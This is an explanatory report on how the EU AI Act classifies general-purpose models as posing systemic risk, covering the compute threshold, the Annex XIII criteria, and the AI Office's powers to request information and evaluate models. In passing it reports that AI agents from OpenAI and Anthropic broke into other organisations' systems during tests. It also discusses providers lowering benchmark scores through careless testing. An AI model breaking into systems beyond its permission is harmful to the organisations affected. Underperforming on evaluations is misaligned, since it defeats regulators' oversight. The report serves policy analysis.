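# What information the EU needs to classify general-purpose AI models as posing systemic risk

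## How the AI Act classifies models, and why training compute is only a proxy

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it in June 2024 and amended it in 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026 includes these amendments.

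Much of the Act concerns AI systems with a particular purpose, such as software that scores loan applicants. Chapter V concerns general-purpose AI models, the large models that other companies use to build chatbots, coding assistants and search tools. The company or body that places such a model on the EU market, called its provider, must document it. If the model has "systemic risk", the provider must also notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these providers.

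In practice, training compute alone determines which models fall into the stricter class. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), and the threshold is 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 processor performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of these processors. A real training run would need more, because processors run below their rated speed during training.

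The law also allows classification on other grounds, including capability, data, autonomy and number of users. Assessing these requires far more information than a single count of operations.

### Three definitions

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become a component of many different products. The definition applies however the provider sells or releases the model, but it excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. It mentions training on large amounts of data only as an example, and it sets no minimum size or amount of compute.

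Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the ones "recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 3*). This standard is relative, so applying it to a model requires comparing that model with the most advanced ones. A model that meets the standard at release may no longer meet it a year later, even if the model hasn't changed. The word "recorded" also implies that someone has tested the leading models and written down the results, but Article 3 does not specify who.

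Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the model to the products that companies build on it and the people who use them.

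The definition includes reach as a reason why a risk has a large impact, but still requires high-impact capabilities. Read strictly, it excludes a mediocre model with a hundred million users, whatever damage the model's errors do. The Act's preamble is broader. According to AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, a model should count as presenting systemic risks if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but create no duties of their own, so a large number of users may not be enough on its own to classify a model as posing systemic risk.

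### Two routes into the class

Article 51(1) classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk if it meets either of two conditions. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* reproduces both from the consolidated text.

Under point (a), a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities. These must be evaluated using "appropriate technical tools and methodologies", including indicators and benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The article does not specify any benchmark or passing score.

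Under point (b), the designation route, the Commission decides that a particular model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent" to those in point (a), taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII. It can act on its own initiative or after a qualified alert, a formal warning from the Act's scientific panel. The words "or an impact" are the strongest textual support for the view that wide use could be enough. In published answers to questions about the Act, the Commission has described designation as a way to capture models with an impact equivalent to that of the most advanced ones, and has listed the number of users as one of the criteria.

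Article 51(2) sets the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which is part of the capability route. If a provider used more than that amount to train a model, the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. It does so because the number of operations is easier to establish than whether the model matches the best. The presumption can be wrong, and a provider may try to show that it is, through a procedure covered in the later discussion of designation and rebuttal.

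The compute threshold therefore settles who bears the burden of proof, not which models pose systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP belongs to the class, even if it turned out badly and may lack the capabilities the class is meant for. A model that equals the leading models after only 5 × 10^24 FLOP is below the threshold but still meets the wording of point (a). The provider has to rebut the presumption for a model above the threshold. Without that presumption, the Commission must build its case from evidence about the model, most of which the provider holds.

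Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts, a kind of secondary legislation, to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators when technological change makes this necessary. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples. The paragraph refers to "the thresholds listed in paragraphs 1 and 2", but paragraph 1 contains no number. In the July 2026 text, the compute figure is still the only quantity in Article 51.

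### The seven criteria of Annex XIII

When deciding whether to designate a model as posing systemic risk, the Commission "shall take into account" seven criteria. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, gives their current wording. It matches the older copy in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, so the 2026 amendments did not change the list.

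| Point | Criterion in plain words | What someone would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model | The exact count, and whether it covers all parameters or only those that are active for a given input |
| (b) | Quality or size of the data set, for example in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads) | How much data went into training, where it came from and how the provider filtered it |
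| (c) | Training compute, in FLOP or through estimates of cost, time or energy | The total over every stage that counts, or bills, running times and power use good enough to estimate it |
| (d) | Types of input and output, the state-of-the-art thresholds for each type, and special types such as biological sequences | What the model takes in and produces, and how well the best current models of that type perform |
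| (e) | Benchmarks and evaluations, including tasks done without extra training, ability to learn new tasks, autonomy, scalability and tools | Test results along with the conditions of the test, and which tools the model can operate |
| (f) | High impact on the internal market through reach, presumed from 10,000 registered business users established in the Union | How many registered businesses have access to the model, and where each is established |
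| (g) | Number of registered end-users | How many people hold accounts, with duplicates taken out |

The criteria require different kinds of information. Parameters, data and compute are inputs to training, which a provider can look up in its own records. Modalities and evaluations concern what the model can do, which someone has to test. User counts depend on how the model spreads after release, partly through other companies' products, where the model's provider may not see who is using it.

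Compute is also a criterion here, as point (c), so a designation adds evidence to the compute figure rather than discarding it. If there is no reliable count of operations, the AI Office can use the estimated cost, duration or energy use of the training run instead, which helps when it has no access to the training logs.

Point (f) is the only criterion with a numerical threshold. Making a model available to 10,000 business users in the Union triggers a presumption about its reach, regardless of how much those businesses use it. This presumption is weaker than the one in Article 51(2), which places a model above 10^25 FLOP in the systemic-risk class unless the provider rebuts it. Meeting the threshold in (f) settles only one of seven criteria, and the Commission must still decide whether to classify the model. Point (g) sets no threshold and does not limit the count to users in the Union.

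The Annex gives no weights or cut-offs for the other criteria. Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". Point (b) covers both the quality and the size of the data and suggests tokens as a measure, but tokens can only measure size. Point (d) refers to state-of-the-art thresholds for each modality, but no one maintains such thresholds.

Annex XIII omits some factors that plausibly matter. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, a legal commentary, notes that the Act elsewhere recognises release and distribution strategies, and the possibility of removing a model's safeguards, as influences on systemic risk. Neither is an Annex XIII criterion. The Annex also has no criterion for how much users depend on a model, so ten thousand firms that use it to draft marketing emails count the same as ten thousand that use it to run payroll or triage patients.

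### Why legislators chose a count of operations

Most policy arguments for using compute predate 2025. Heim and Koessler made one of the fullest while the Act was coming into force, defending compute as a first filter.

A large part of their case is that training compute is one of the few numbers a regulator can get before a model is released. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will take before it begins, because they have to reserve and pay for the processors. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists or count its users before release. Recital 111 acknowledges that the full range of a model's capabilities may become clearer only once it is on the market.

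Compute is also easy to report. The provider only has to multiply and add quantities it already has, whereas a serious evaluation requires specialists, access to the model and much debate about whether the test was fair. Because compute costs money, a threshold in FLOP is roughly a threshold in spending, so it applies to the companies that can best afford the obligations and exempts most small ones.

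Training compute is also harder to manipulate than benchmark scores. Providers can lower a model's score by testing it carelessly or leaving out tools that would have helped it. To lower training compute, they have to use less of it, which for a given architecture and training method also reduces the capability the regulator cares about. Misreporting compute is riskier too, since many developers rent their processors, and Heim and Koessler point out that the suppliers could confirm the usage without seeing any trade secrets.

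Training compute is linked to risk through a chain of correlations. Scaling laws, which researchers have measured across many training runs, link more compute to lower prediction error. Lower error tends to go with broader and stronger abilities. A model with stronger abilities is more useful to someone with bad intentions, and more people come to rely on it. Each correlation is weaker than the one before. Heim and Koessler accept this, calling compute "only a crude proxy for model capabilities and an even cruder proxy for risks". They conclude that compute should be used to select which models get a closer look, while evaluations and risk assessments should determine what the provider then has to do.

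The legislators were also tentative about using compute. Recital 111 describes it as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities", according to the state of the art when the Act entered into force, and 10^25 as an "initial threshold". No scientific finding singles out 10^25. The US executive order on AI of October 2023, since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher.

### Where the proxy fails

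The argument about cheating holds only for a given architecture and training method, and both training methods and data selection improve over time. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to reach a certain level of performance halves every year. A model that takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train this year is above the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but a model with the same performance would take 6 × 10^24 FLOP next year and fall below it.

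More efficient training undermines the threshold less than is sometimes claimed. High-impact capabilities are judged against the best current models, so a model that only matches last year's best may no longer qualify. If every leading developer adopts the better methods and uses as much compute as before, their models all stay above 10^25 FLOP. The threshold misses a model when its developer is much more efficient than the others and matches them with a fraction of the compute. Heim and Koessler, responding to Hooker's 2024 critique, expected efficiency gains to weaken the link between compute and capability gradually, whereas Hooker thought compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete.

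Work done after the main training run widens the gap. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more selective set of data, usually took around 1% of the compute of the main run, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from a small robotics model. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, might therefore perform like one well over the threshold while its official count hardly changes. Recital 111 includes fine-tuning in the total, but a 1% increase in the count doesn't reflect a gain equivalent to five times the compute. These percentages describe practice up to 2024. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) cites later commentary that progress in reinforcement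 learning (training by trial, error and reward) and in compute efficiency had challenged the threshold before the EU had properly begun to use it.

Distillation is a more direct way around the compute count. A developer has a strong model produce a large number of answers, then trains a smaller model on them. The smaller model thereby gains abilities that came from the compute used to train the stronger one. Recital 111 partly addresses this by counting "synthetic data generation" towards the total, which covers the compute used to produce the answers. However, its examples do not include training the stronger model, which took far more compute. If the stronger model belongs to another company, the provider of the smaller one may not know how much compute that training used.

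The count excludes computation at the time of use, because the recital covers only what happens "prior to deployment". Many models give better answers when they work through a problem at length, or make several attempts and keep the best. The same training figure can therefore correspond to different levels of performance, depending on how much the user is willing to spend per question and which tools the model has. Refining the training count can't fix this, because it would still not measure how the model is used.

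Hacker and colleagues raise a more basic objection about what the Act tries to measure. In finance, where regulators have worked with the concept for decades, systemic risk depends on how failures spread between institutions, and only partly on the size or sophistication of any single bank. By analogy, a small model embedded in critical infrastructure may pose more systemic risk than a very large one connected to few other systems. Their example is a leading language model with a systematic bias, which would carry the same error into hiring, lending and content moderation at once. They see no reason why large-scale manipulation, discrimination or false output should count as systemic only when the most advanced models cause it. They note that the EU's own Digital Services Act assigns systemic-risk duties to online platforms and search engines by reach, with a threshold of 45 million average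 monthly users in the Union.

Heim and Koessler's partial answer is that other rules can deal with dangerous models trained with little compute. The AI Act regulates high-risk uses separately, whatever the size of the model. But those rules apply to one application at a time, and the worry here is an error shared by many applications. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) examines this part of the problem. It is an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and does not state the Commission's position.

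A model can also be highly capable but have few users. Mondaq's commentary describes how Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected partners. Such a model looks minor if judged by its number of users but not if its cyber capabilities are evaluated, so a regulator with only one of these facts would misjudge it.

Meanwhile, the compute threshold has started to capture too many models. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute grows about four-fold a year. At that rate it grows 32-fold in two and a half years, so a threshold that only a handful of models once passed ends up including many. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. The Commission has said that the threshold should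 continue to single out the most advanced models, but according to Bertuzzi it had not committed to an update, despite calls for one from experts and EU governments.

Raising the compute threshold would reduce the number of models it covers, but it would also miss more of the efficient, distilled or heavily fine-tuned models that already fall below it. Lowering it would do the reverse. No threshold can avoid both including too many models and missing others, because models with the same training compute now differ too much from one another. This is the strongest reason to look at the other criteria, but they don't seem to be the Commission's first priority. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note seen by the news service MLex. The note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities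 and the systemic-risk criteria among the items the Commission had de-prioritised. It was unclear whether that meant no action on the criteria in 2026.

Under Recital 111, thresholds, tools and benchmarks should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, its capabilities and the associated systemic risk. That is a demanding standard for any new measure. Compute meets it less well than it did in 2023, but it is a single number that a provider can produce before release and an outsider can sometimes check. The remaining questions are which facts could replace or supplement compute, who holds them, and whether the Commission can trust what it is told.

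## What providers must report and what the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can learn about a general-purpose AI model through seven legal channels. Only notification requires a provider to report information without being asked. For the rest, the AI Office has to request information, test the model, or wait for an expert, a business customer or an employee to raise a concern. Providers must also report serious incidents, but only once their models are in the systemic-risk class.

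Most of these channels exist to check whether providers comply with the Act. Deciding whether a model's capabilities or impact put it in the systemic-risk class requires partly different information.

| Channel | Who acts | When | What the AI Office gets | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notification, Article 52(1) | Provider | At most two weeks after the model meets the capability condition, or after it becomes known that it will | Information showing that the model meets the condition | Fine for failing to notify |
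| Technical documentation, Article 53 | Provider writes it and keeps it current | When an authority asks for it | At least the contents of Annex XI | Fine for missing or inadequate documentation |
| Request for information, Article 91 | Commission asks, provider answers | By the deadline in the request | Documentation and additional information | Fine for no answer, or for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading one |
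| Evaluation, Article 92 | AI Office or experts it appoints | By the deadline in the access decision | Access to the model itself | Fine for refusing access |
| Qualified alert, Article 90 | Scientific panel | When it has reason to suspect a risk, or that a model belongs in the class | A reasoned account of the facts | None under Article 101 |
| Complaint, Article 89(2) | Company that builds on the model | When it believes that the provider has broken the Act | A reasoned allegation, ideally with evidence | None under Article 101 |
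| Whistleblower report | Person with a professional link to a provider or deployer | After learning of a possible breach | Inside information, anonymously if the person wishes | None under Article 101 |

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher once turnover passes €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the provider and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. Article 101 applies only to providers of general-purpose models, so it sets no fine for a customer or employee who submits false information.

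### Notification within two weeks

Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission when its model has high-impact capabilities, the condition in Article 51(1), point (a). The European Commission's *Article 52* gives the provider at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". The provider must also send the information needed to show that the model meets it.

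A model above the compute threshold presents little difficulty. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* notes that providers plan their compute in advance. The two-week notification deadline may therefore pass while the model is still in training. This means the AI Office hears about the model early but gets little information about it. A compute figure is enough to establish the presumption, so it is probably enough for the notification too, without benchmark scores or an estimate of future users.

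Below the compute threshold, it is less clear whether providers must notify. Article 52(1) refers to the capability condition, not to the compute figure in Article 51(2). Read literally, the article requires a provider that matched the leading models with 5 × 10^24 FLOP to notify, just as it would with ten times as much compute. The Commission's non-binding summary of the article supports this reading, because it lists meeting "the compute threshold or high-impact capabilities" as grounds for notification. Recital 112 supports a narrower reading, because it ties the duty to the requirements "that lead to the presumption", and only compute leads to it. But a recital can't narrow the article it explains, so the literal reading is stronger.

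A small developer may not know whether the duty applies to it. It can run public benchmarks and look up other companies' results, but the law sets no threshold score, so the developer can't tell how many of those results its model has to match, or how closely. It also can't run these tests until it has trained the model.

The two-week deadline starts when the model meets the condition, whether or not the provider has noticed, so on paper a provider can't escape the duty to report by avoiding tests. Ignorance can still protect it from a fine, because the Commission can fine only an intentional or negligent breach. A company that advertised its model as equal to the best on the market would struggle to claim ignorance. One that ran few tests and made no claims has a better defence, which gives developers below the threshold a mild incentive not to test thoroughly. The Commission can still designate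 such a model if it learns of it some other way.

### Technical documentation

Every provider, apart from the open-source providers discussed below, must write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the documentation to cover the model's training and testing and "the results of its evaluation", and to contain at least the information in Annex XI. The provider gives the documentation to the AI Office or a national authority only on request.

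Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)* reproduces Annex XI in full. Section 1 applies to all providers, and Section 2 applies to providers of systemic-risk models. Section 1 was not written with the Annex XIII criteria in mind and covers them unevenly.

| Annex XIII criterion | What Section 1 of Annex XI requires | What classification would still need |
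|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | Architecture and number of parameters | A rule on whether to count all parameters or only active ones |
| (b) Data | Type, origin and curation of the data, number of data points, how the provider obtained and selected them | Size in tokens, and some measure of quality |
| (c) Training compute | Computational resources, training time, known or estimated energy use | Cost, where the other figures are missing |
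| (d) Inputs and outputs | Modality and format | Performance relative to the best models of the same type |
| (e) Benchmarks and evaluations | No entry, although Article 53 itself mentions evaluation results | Results, with the methods and criteria behind them |
| (f) Business users | Release date and methods of distribution | The number of registered business users and where each is established |
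| (g) End-users | Release date and methods of distribution | The number of registered end-users |

The documentation covers what went into the model well, but it has little on what the model can do and almost nothing on who uses it. Even for what went into the model, providers must supply information only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". A provider that considers its model low-risk may therefore supply less detail, even though the AI Office might want to check that judgement.

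Many of the largest providers work from the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. The Code's Transparency chapter provides a Model Documentation Form, a template for recording the required items. The chapter covers Annex XII, which lists what a provider must tell companies that build on its model, and Section 1 of Annex XI (European Commission, 2025). It doesn't cover Section 2 of Annex XI, so a provider can complete the form without giving the evaluation detail that classification most needs.

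The AI Office can legally use this documentation to classify a model. Article 53 lets it request the documentation without giving a reason related to compliance, and the Code states that the information is meant to help the authorities carry out their tasks under the Act, which include classification. However, the contents of the documentation make it hard to use for this purpose.

Evaluation results are the clearest example. The AI Office needs them to judge whether a model has high-impact capabilities, yet Annex XI requires a detailed account of them only for models already classified as posing systemic risk. Article 53(1)(a) also applies to providers of other general-purpose models and treats Annex XI as a minimum, so a provider that has tested its model should record the results. But it does not require providers to run tests. That duty is in Article 55, which covers only systemic-risk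 models, so providers of other models may have few results to give the AI Office.

The most advanced models are mostly classified as posing systemic risk already, so their providers must give the AI Office full evaluation results. The AI Office can use these to work out what the leading models can do, but it may have no comparable results for the model it wants to classify.

Open-source models raise a similar problem. Article 53(2) exempts providers from the documentation duty if they release their model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so the AI Office may lack the documents that would show whether a model qualifies for it.

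In practice, the AI Office loses less information than it would with a closed model. Anyone can count the parameters of a model with published weights and test it without permission, and the provider must still publish a summary of the training content. But nobody can tell from the weights how much compute the training used or exactly which data went into it.

Whether the open-source exemption applies also depends on how a model enters the systemic-risk class. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model belongs to the class because of its capabilities, so an open-source model that matches the most capable models falls outside the exemption even if no authority has noticed. A model that enters by designation keeps the exemption until the Commission decides, so the Commission must prepare its case without the documentation.

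The Commission could close part of the gap itself. Article 53(5) allows it to prescribe methods for calculating compute and energy use, and Article 53(6) allows it to amend Annex XI by delegated act "in light of evolving technological developments". Moving basic evaluation results into Section 1 of the annex would fit that wording well, given how much the tests have changed. Adding user numbers would be harder to justify as a response to technological developments.

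### Requests for information

Article 91 of the AI Act also lets the Commission request the documentation a provider has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or additional information beyond it that is "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Lawyers may reply for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they send. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, which in straightforward cases may make a formal request unnecessary.

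The only purpose Article 91(1) names for requesting additional information is assessing a provider's compliance. The Commission can still ask many questions about classification, because Article 52(1) requires providers to notify it of models with high-impact capabilities. To establish whether a provider broke this rule by failing to notify, the Commission has to find out whether the model has such capabilities. Test results, compute and training data are all relevant evidence.

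Providers do not have to notify the Commission when a model becomes popular, so a question about registered business users, sent to a provider whose model is not classified as posing systemic risk, would not relate to any obvious breach. The criteria on reach are therefore the hardest to investigate under Article 91(1), and they are also the ones on which the standard documentation provides the least information.

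Article 53(3) requires providers, including open-source ones, to cooperate "as necessary" with the Commission in the exercise of its powers, which include designating models as posing systemic risk. Refusing to cooperate with a designation would therefore breach the Act. But the paragraph sets no procedure or deadline, so it is a weak basis for demanding a specific figure by a specific date.

Article 91(3) is more promising. If the scientific panel makes a duly substantiated request, the Commission may ask a provider for information where this is necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks. Those tasks include advising on classification, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Article 91(3) mistakenly places the tasks in Article 68(2), which Article 92 cites for the criteria that experts must meet. They are in Article 68(3). A court would probably disregard the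 error, but a provider that wanted to resist a request would point it out.

### The requests of August 2026

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the market when the duties began have a transition period, so what the AI Office can enforce depends partly on a model's release date.

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, dates the requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A commentary on Mondaq gives 29 August, but that is too late for the first requests, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported them on 26 August.

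Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that there were two groups of recipients. The Commission asked one group, made up of some developers of the most advanced models, how they protect their models and physical infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of a model after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies, and said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them.

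The Commission asked a second, larger group of more than 30 companies to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

Later accounts distinguish less clearly between the groups. Arab48 wrote on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies about safety and security from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. According to Mätzler, providers of systemic-risk models received questions about their duties under Article 55 in addition to the general questions, which may explain the difference.

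All of these questions concern compliance. The accounts include no questions about how a model compares with the leading ones or how many people use it. Mätzler comes closest to discussing classification, remarking that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk themselves. If so, the AI Office is relying on providers to classify their own models, at least initially.

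The requests' title, "Simple request for information", may mislead. According to Mondaq's commentary, for certain AI systems, as opposed to models, the Act distinguishes simple requests, which a company need not answer, from requests by formal decision. Article 91 makes no such distinction and states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". According to Euractiv, the Commission sends a further request if the original goes unanswered and only then considers a fine, though Article 101 would allow a fine without that step.

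By October the Commission had linked the requests to particular companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a wire report on cash.ch. In tests over the summer, AI agents from both had broken into other organisations' systems. The companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to a Reuters report carried in Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*, and officials said then that they might follow up formally. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a second-hand account of a Euronews report, states that the AI Office sent its requests after finding those voluntary disclosures insufficient. The subjects Virkkunen listed in October (security, external evaluation and monitoring of use) match those of August, so these were probably the same requests.

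Bot Mutiny also notes that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's definition excludes models that have not yet reached the market, so a provider may argue that the AI Office has no right to ask about an incident involving such a model. This would also matter for classification, because behaviour during testing is some of the earliest evidence of what a model can do.

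### Evaluations and qualified alerts

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the Act's powers over providers as a series of escalating steps that starts with requests for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office may also evaluate a model after consulting the board of member-state representatives. It may do so to assess compliance when requests for information have not produced enough (point (a)), or to investigate Union-level systemic risks of general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk" (point (b)).

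The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, added detailed rules. A decision requesting access must specify the technical means, the components of the model, the conditions and the time limit. Besides an API, the interface through which customers' software sends queries to a model, the Commission may request access to the weights, the source code and the hosting infrastructure. Evaluators may inspect and change the state of the system while they interact with it, and they can have every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The provider must not impose constraints that materially impede the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators were doing.

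The Act mentions only APIs and further technical means "including source code". The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, welcomed the broader list in its April comments on the draft. With this much access, evaluators could establish a model's capabilities far more reliably than from a provider's report. The question is whether the AI Office may use this access before it has classified the model.

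Point (b) of Article 92(1) seems to rule out evaluating a model to determine whether it poses systemic risk, since it covers models already in the systemic-risk class. On a strict reading, a provider could argue that its model isn't in the class and that the AI Office therefore has no right to investigate whether it is. The implementing regulation doesn't settle the matter, because it allows access only for the objectives in Article 92(1).

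The AI Office can also use the compliance ground in point (a), though this is slower. It can ask for evidence on whether a provider should have notified its model, and evaluate the model if the answers are insufficient. This depends on the duty to notify applying to providers of models below the compute threshold, which is the better reading of Article 52(1) but a disputed one.

A qualified alert from the scientific panel gives the Commission a more direct basis for seeking information on classification. The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel send an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that a model "meets the conditions referred to in Article 51". The Commission may then use its powers to request information and evaluate models "for the purpose of assessing the matter". If the alert concerns the Article 51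 conditions, that matter is whether the model should be classified as posing systemic risk.

Article 92 has its own list of grounds, and point (b) mentions only alerts about a concrete risk. A provider could object on that basis, but point (b) introduces these alerts with "in particular", which makes them an example and doesn't exclude others. The Act also uses the phrase "with systemic risk" loosely elsewhere. Article 90(3) requires every alert to name a contact at the provider of the model "with systemic risk", even when the panel only suspects that the model belongs in the class. The phrase could plausibly cover suspected models in Article 92 too.

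Article 101 partly supports the provider's side. It penalises refusing access to a "general-purpose AI model or general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", which suggests that the drafters distinguished the two when they wanted to. But the same wording confirms that the AI Office can evaluate models not classified as posing systemic risk in at least some cases. On balance, the text permits the AI Office to evaluate a model for classification after an alert, but a provider would have reasonable arguments for contesting the evaluation.

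According to Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), at least a simple majority of the panel's members must vote for an alert, or 31 if all 60 seats are filled. The panel must set out the relevant facts and its reasons, and send the alert through a secure interface that the AI Office provides. It can use information it has gathered itself and ask the Commission to obtain more under Article 91(3). This makes the panel the most useful channel for classification, since it can trigger an investigation and justify a request for data that a compliance inquiry might not cover, such as user numbers.

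### Complaints and whistleblower reports

Companies that build products on a model often know things about it that its provider doesn't, including how their customers use it. Article 89(2), which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions* reproduces, gives these downstream providers a right to complain to the AI Office. The complaint must describe the facts, identify the rule at issue and explain why the company believes the model's provider broke it.

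The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* requires a company making a complaint to sign a form, show that it qualifies as a downstream provider, and send enough information for the Commission to assess the allegation. The company may write in any official EU language, but it can't remain anonymous, which may deter a business that depends on the provider it is accusing.

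PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* calls the channel narrow by design, because it accepts only alleged breaches of the rules for general-purpose models. A downstream company could report that a provider has concealed a model's abilities or supplied poor documentation, but not that thousands of firms depend on the model, since this breaks no rule. That information might still be valuable for designation, but the form gives the company no reason to supply it.

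It is also somewhat unclear whether downstream providers can complain that a model provider failed to notify. Article 89(2) refers to any infringement of the Act, which includes the notification duty in Article 52(1), but the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* describes the downstream channel as one for complaints related to Articles 53 to 55. The general complaints tool is not an alternative, because it deals with AI systems and excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. Members of the public who have a concern about a model but have not built a product on it have no dedicated channel.

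Employees can use the AI Act Whistleblower Tool, which accepts anonymous reports from people with a professional connection to a provider or deployer. It may be the AI Office's only way to learn that a provider left a strong test result out of its documentation or understated its training compute. An insider can also point to documents that the Commission could then request by name under Article 91. But the tool is for reporting potential breaches, so its reach is limited in the same way as the complaints channel's. An anonymous report is also weak evidence until someone confirms it.

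### Confidentiality

Providers' most sensitive commercial information includes compute figures, data sources, unpublished test results and model weights. Article 78 requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to keep the information they obtain confidential. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality* protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, explicitly including source code. It makes an exception for cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which permits some disclosures, such as those that reveal wrongdoing in the public interest.

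Providers cannot withhold information because it is confidential, but the information must be protected once they hand it over. Under Article 53(7), Article 78 protects trade secrets in the technical documentation, which implies that providers are expected to disclose them. The implementing regulation extends the confidentiality obligation to outside experts. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must check the expert's security arrangements, and a provider may object if it doubts the expert's independence.

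The rules cause more difficulty when the Commission wants to rely on the information it has collected. Classifying a model by its capabilities means comparing it with its rivals, and the best evidence about the rivals may be test results that they supplied in confidence. The provider of the model being classified would want to see those results, if only to argue that the comparison was unfair. In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the implementing regulation normally allows a small number of named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts to read the full file, on condition that they don't pass its contents to the company. It contains no equivalent arrangement for designation, so a provider contesting a designation would have to rely on the general right of access to one's file under the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is itself limited by the protection of business secrets.

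Article 78(2) also limits authorities to requesting strictly necessary data, and requires them to delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it. This makes it harder to compare models, because the AI Office needs to keep records of what the leading ones can do and update them as new models appear. If it collects test results only to check one provider's compliance, it may have to delete them when that inquiry ends. If the Office wants to keep them for later comparisons, it would be safer to name classification as a purpose when it requests them.

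## Records of model size, training data and compute

The first three criteria in Annex XIII, on parameters, training data and compute, overlap. For most language models, compute is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens processed, so any two of these figures give an estimate of the third. A designation that cites all three therefore provides about two independent facts.

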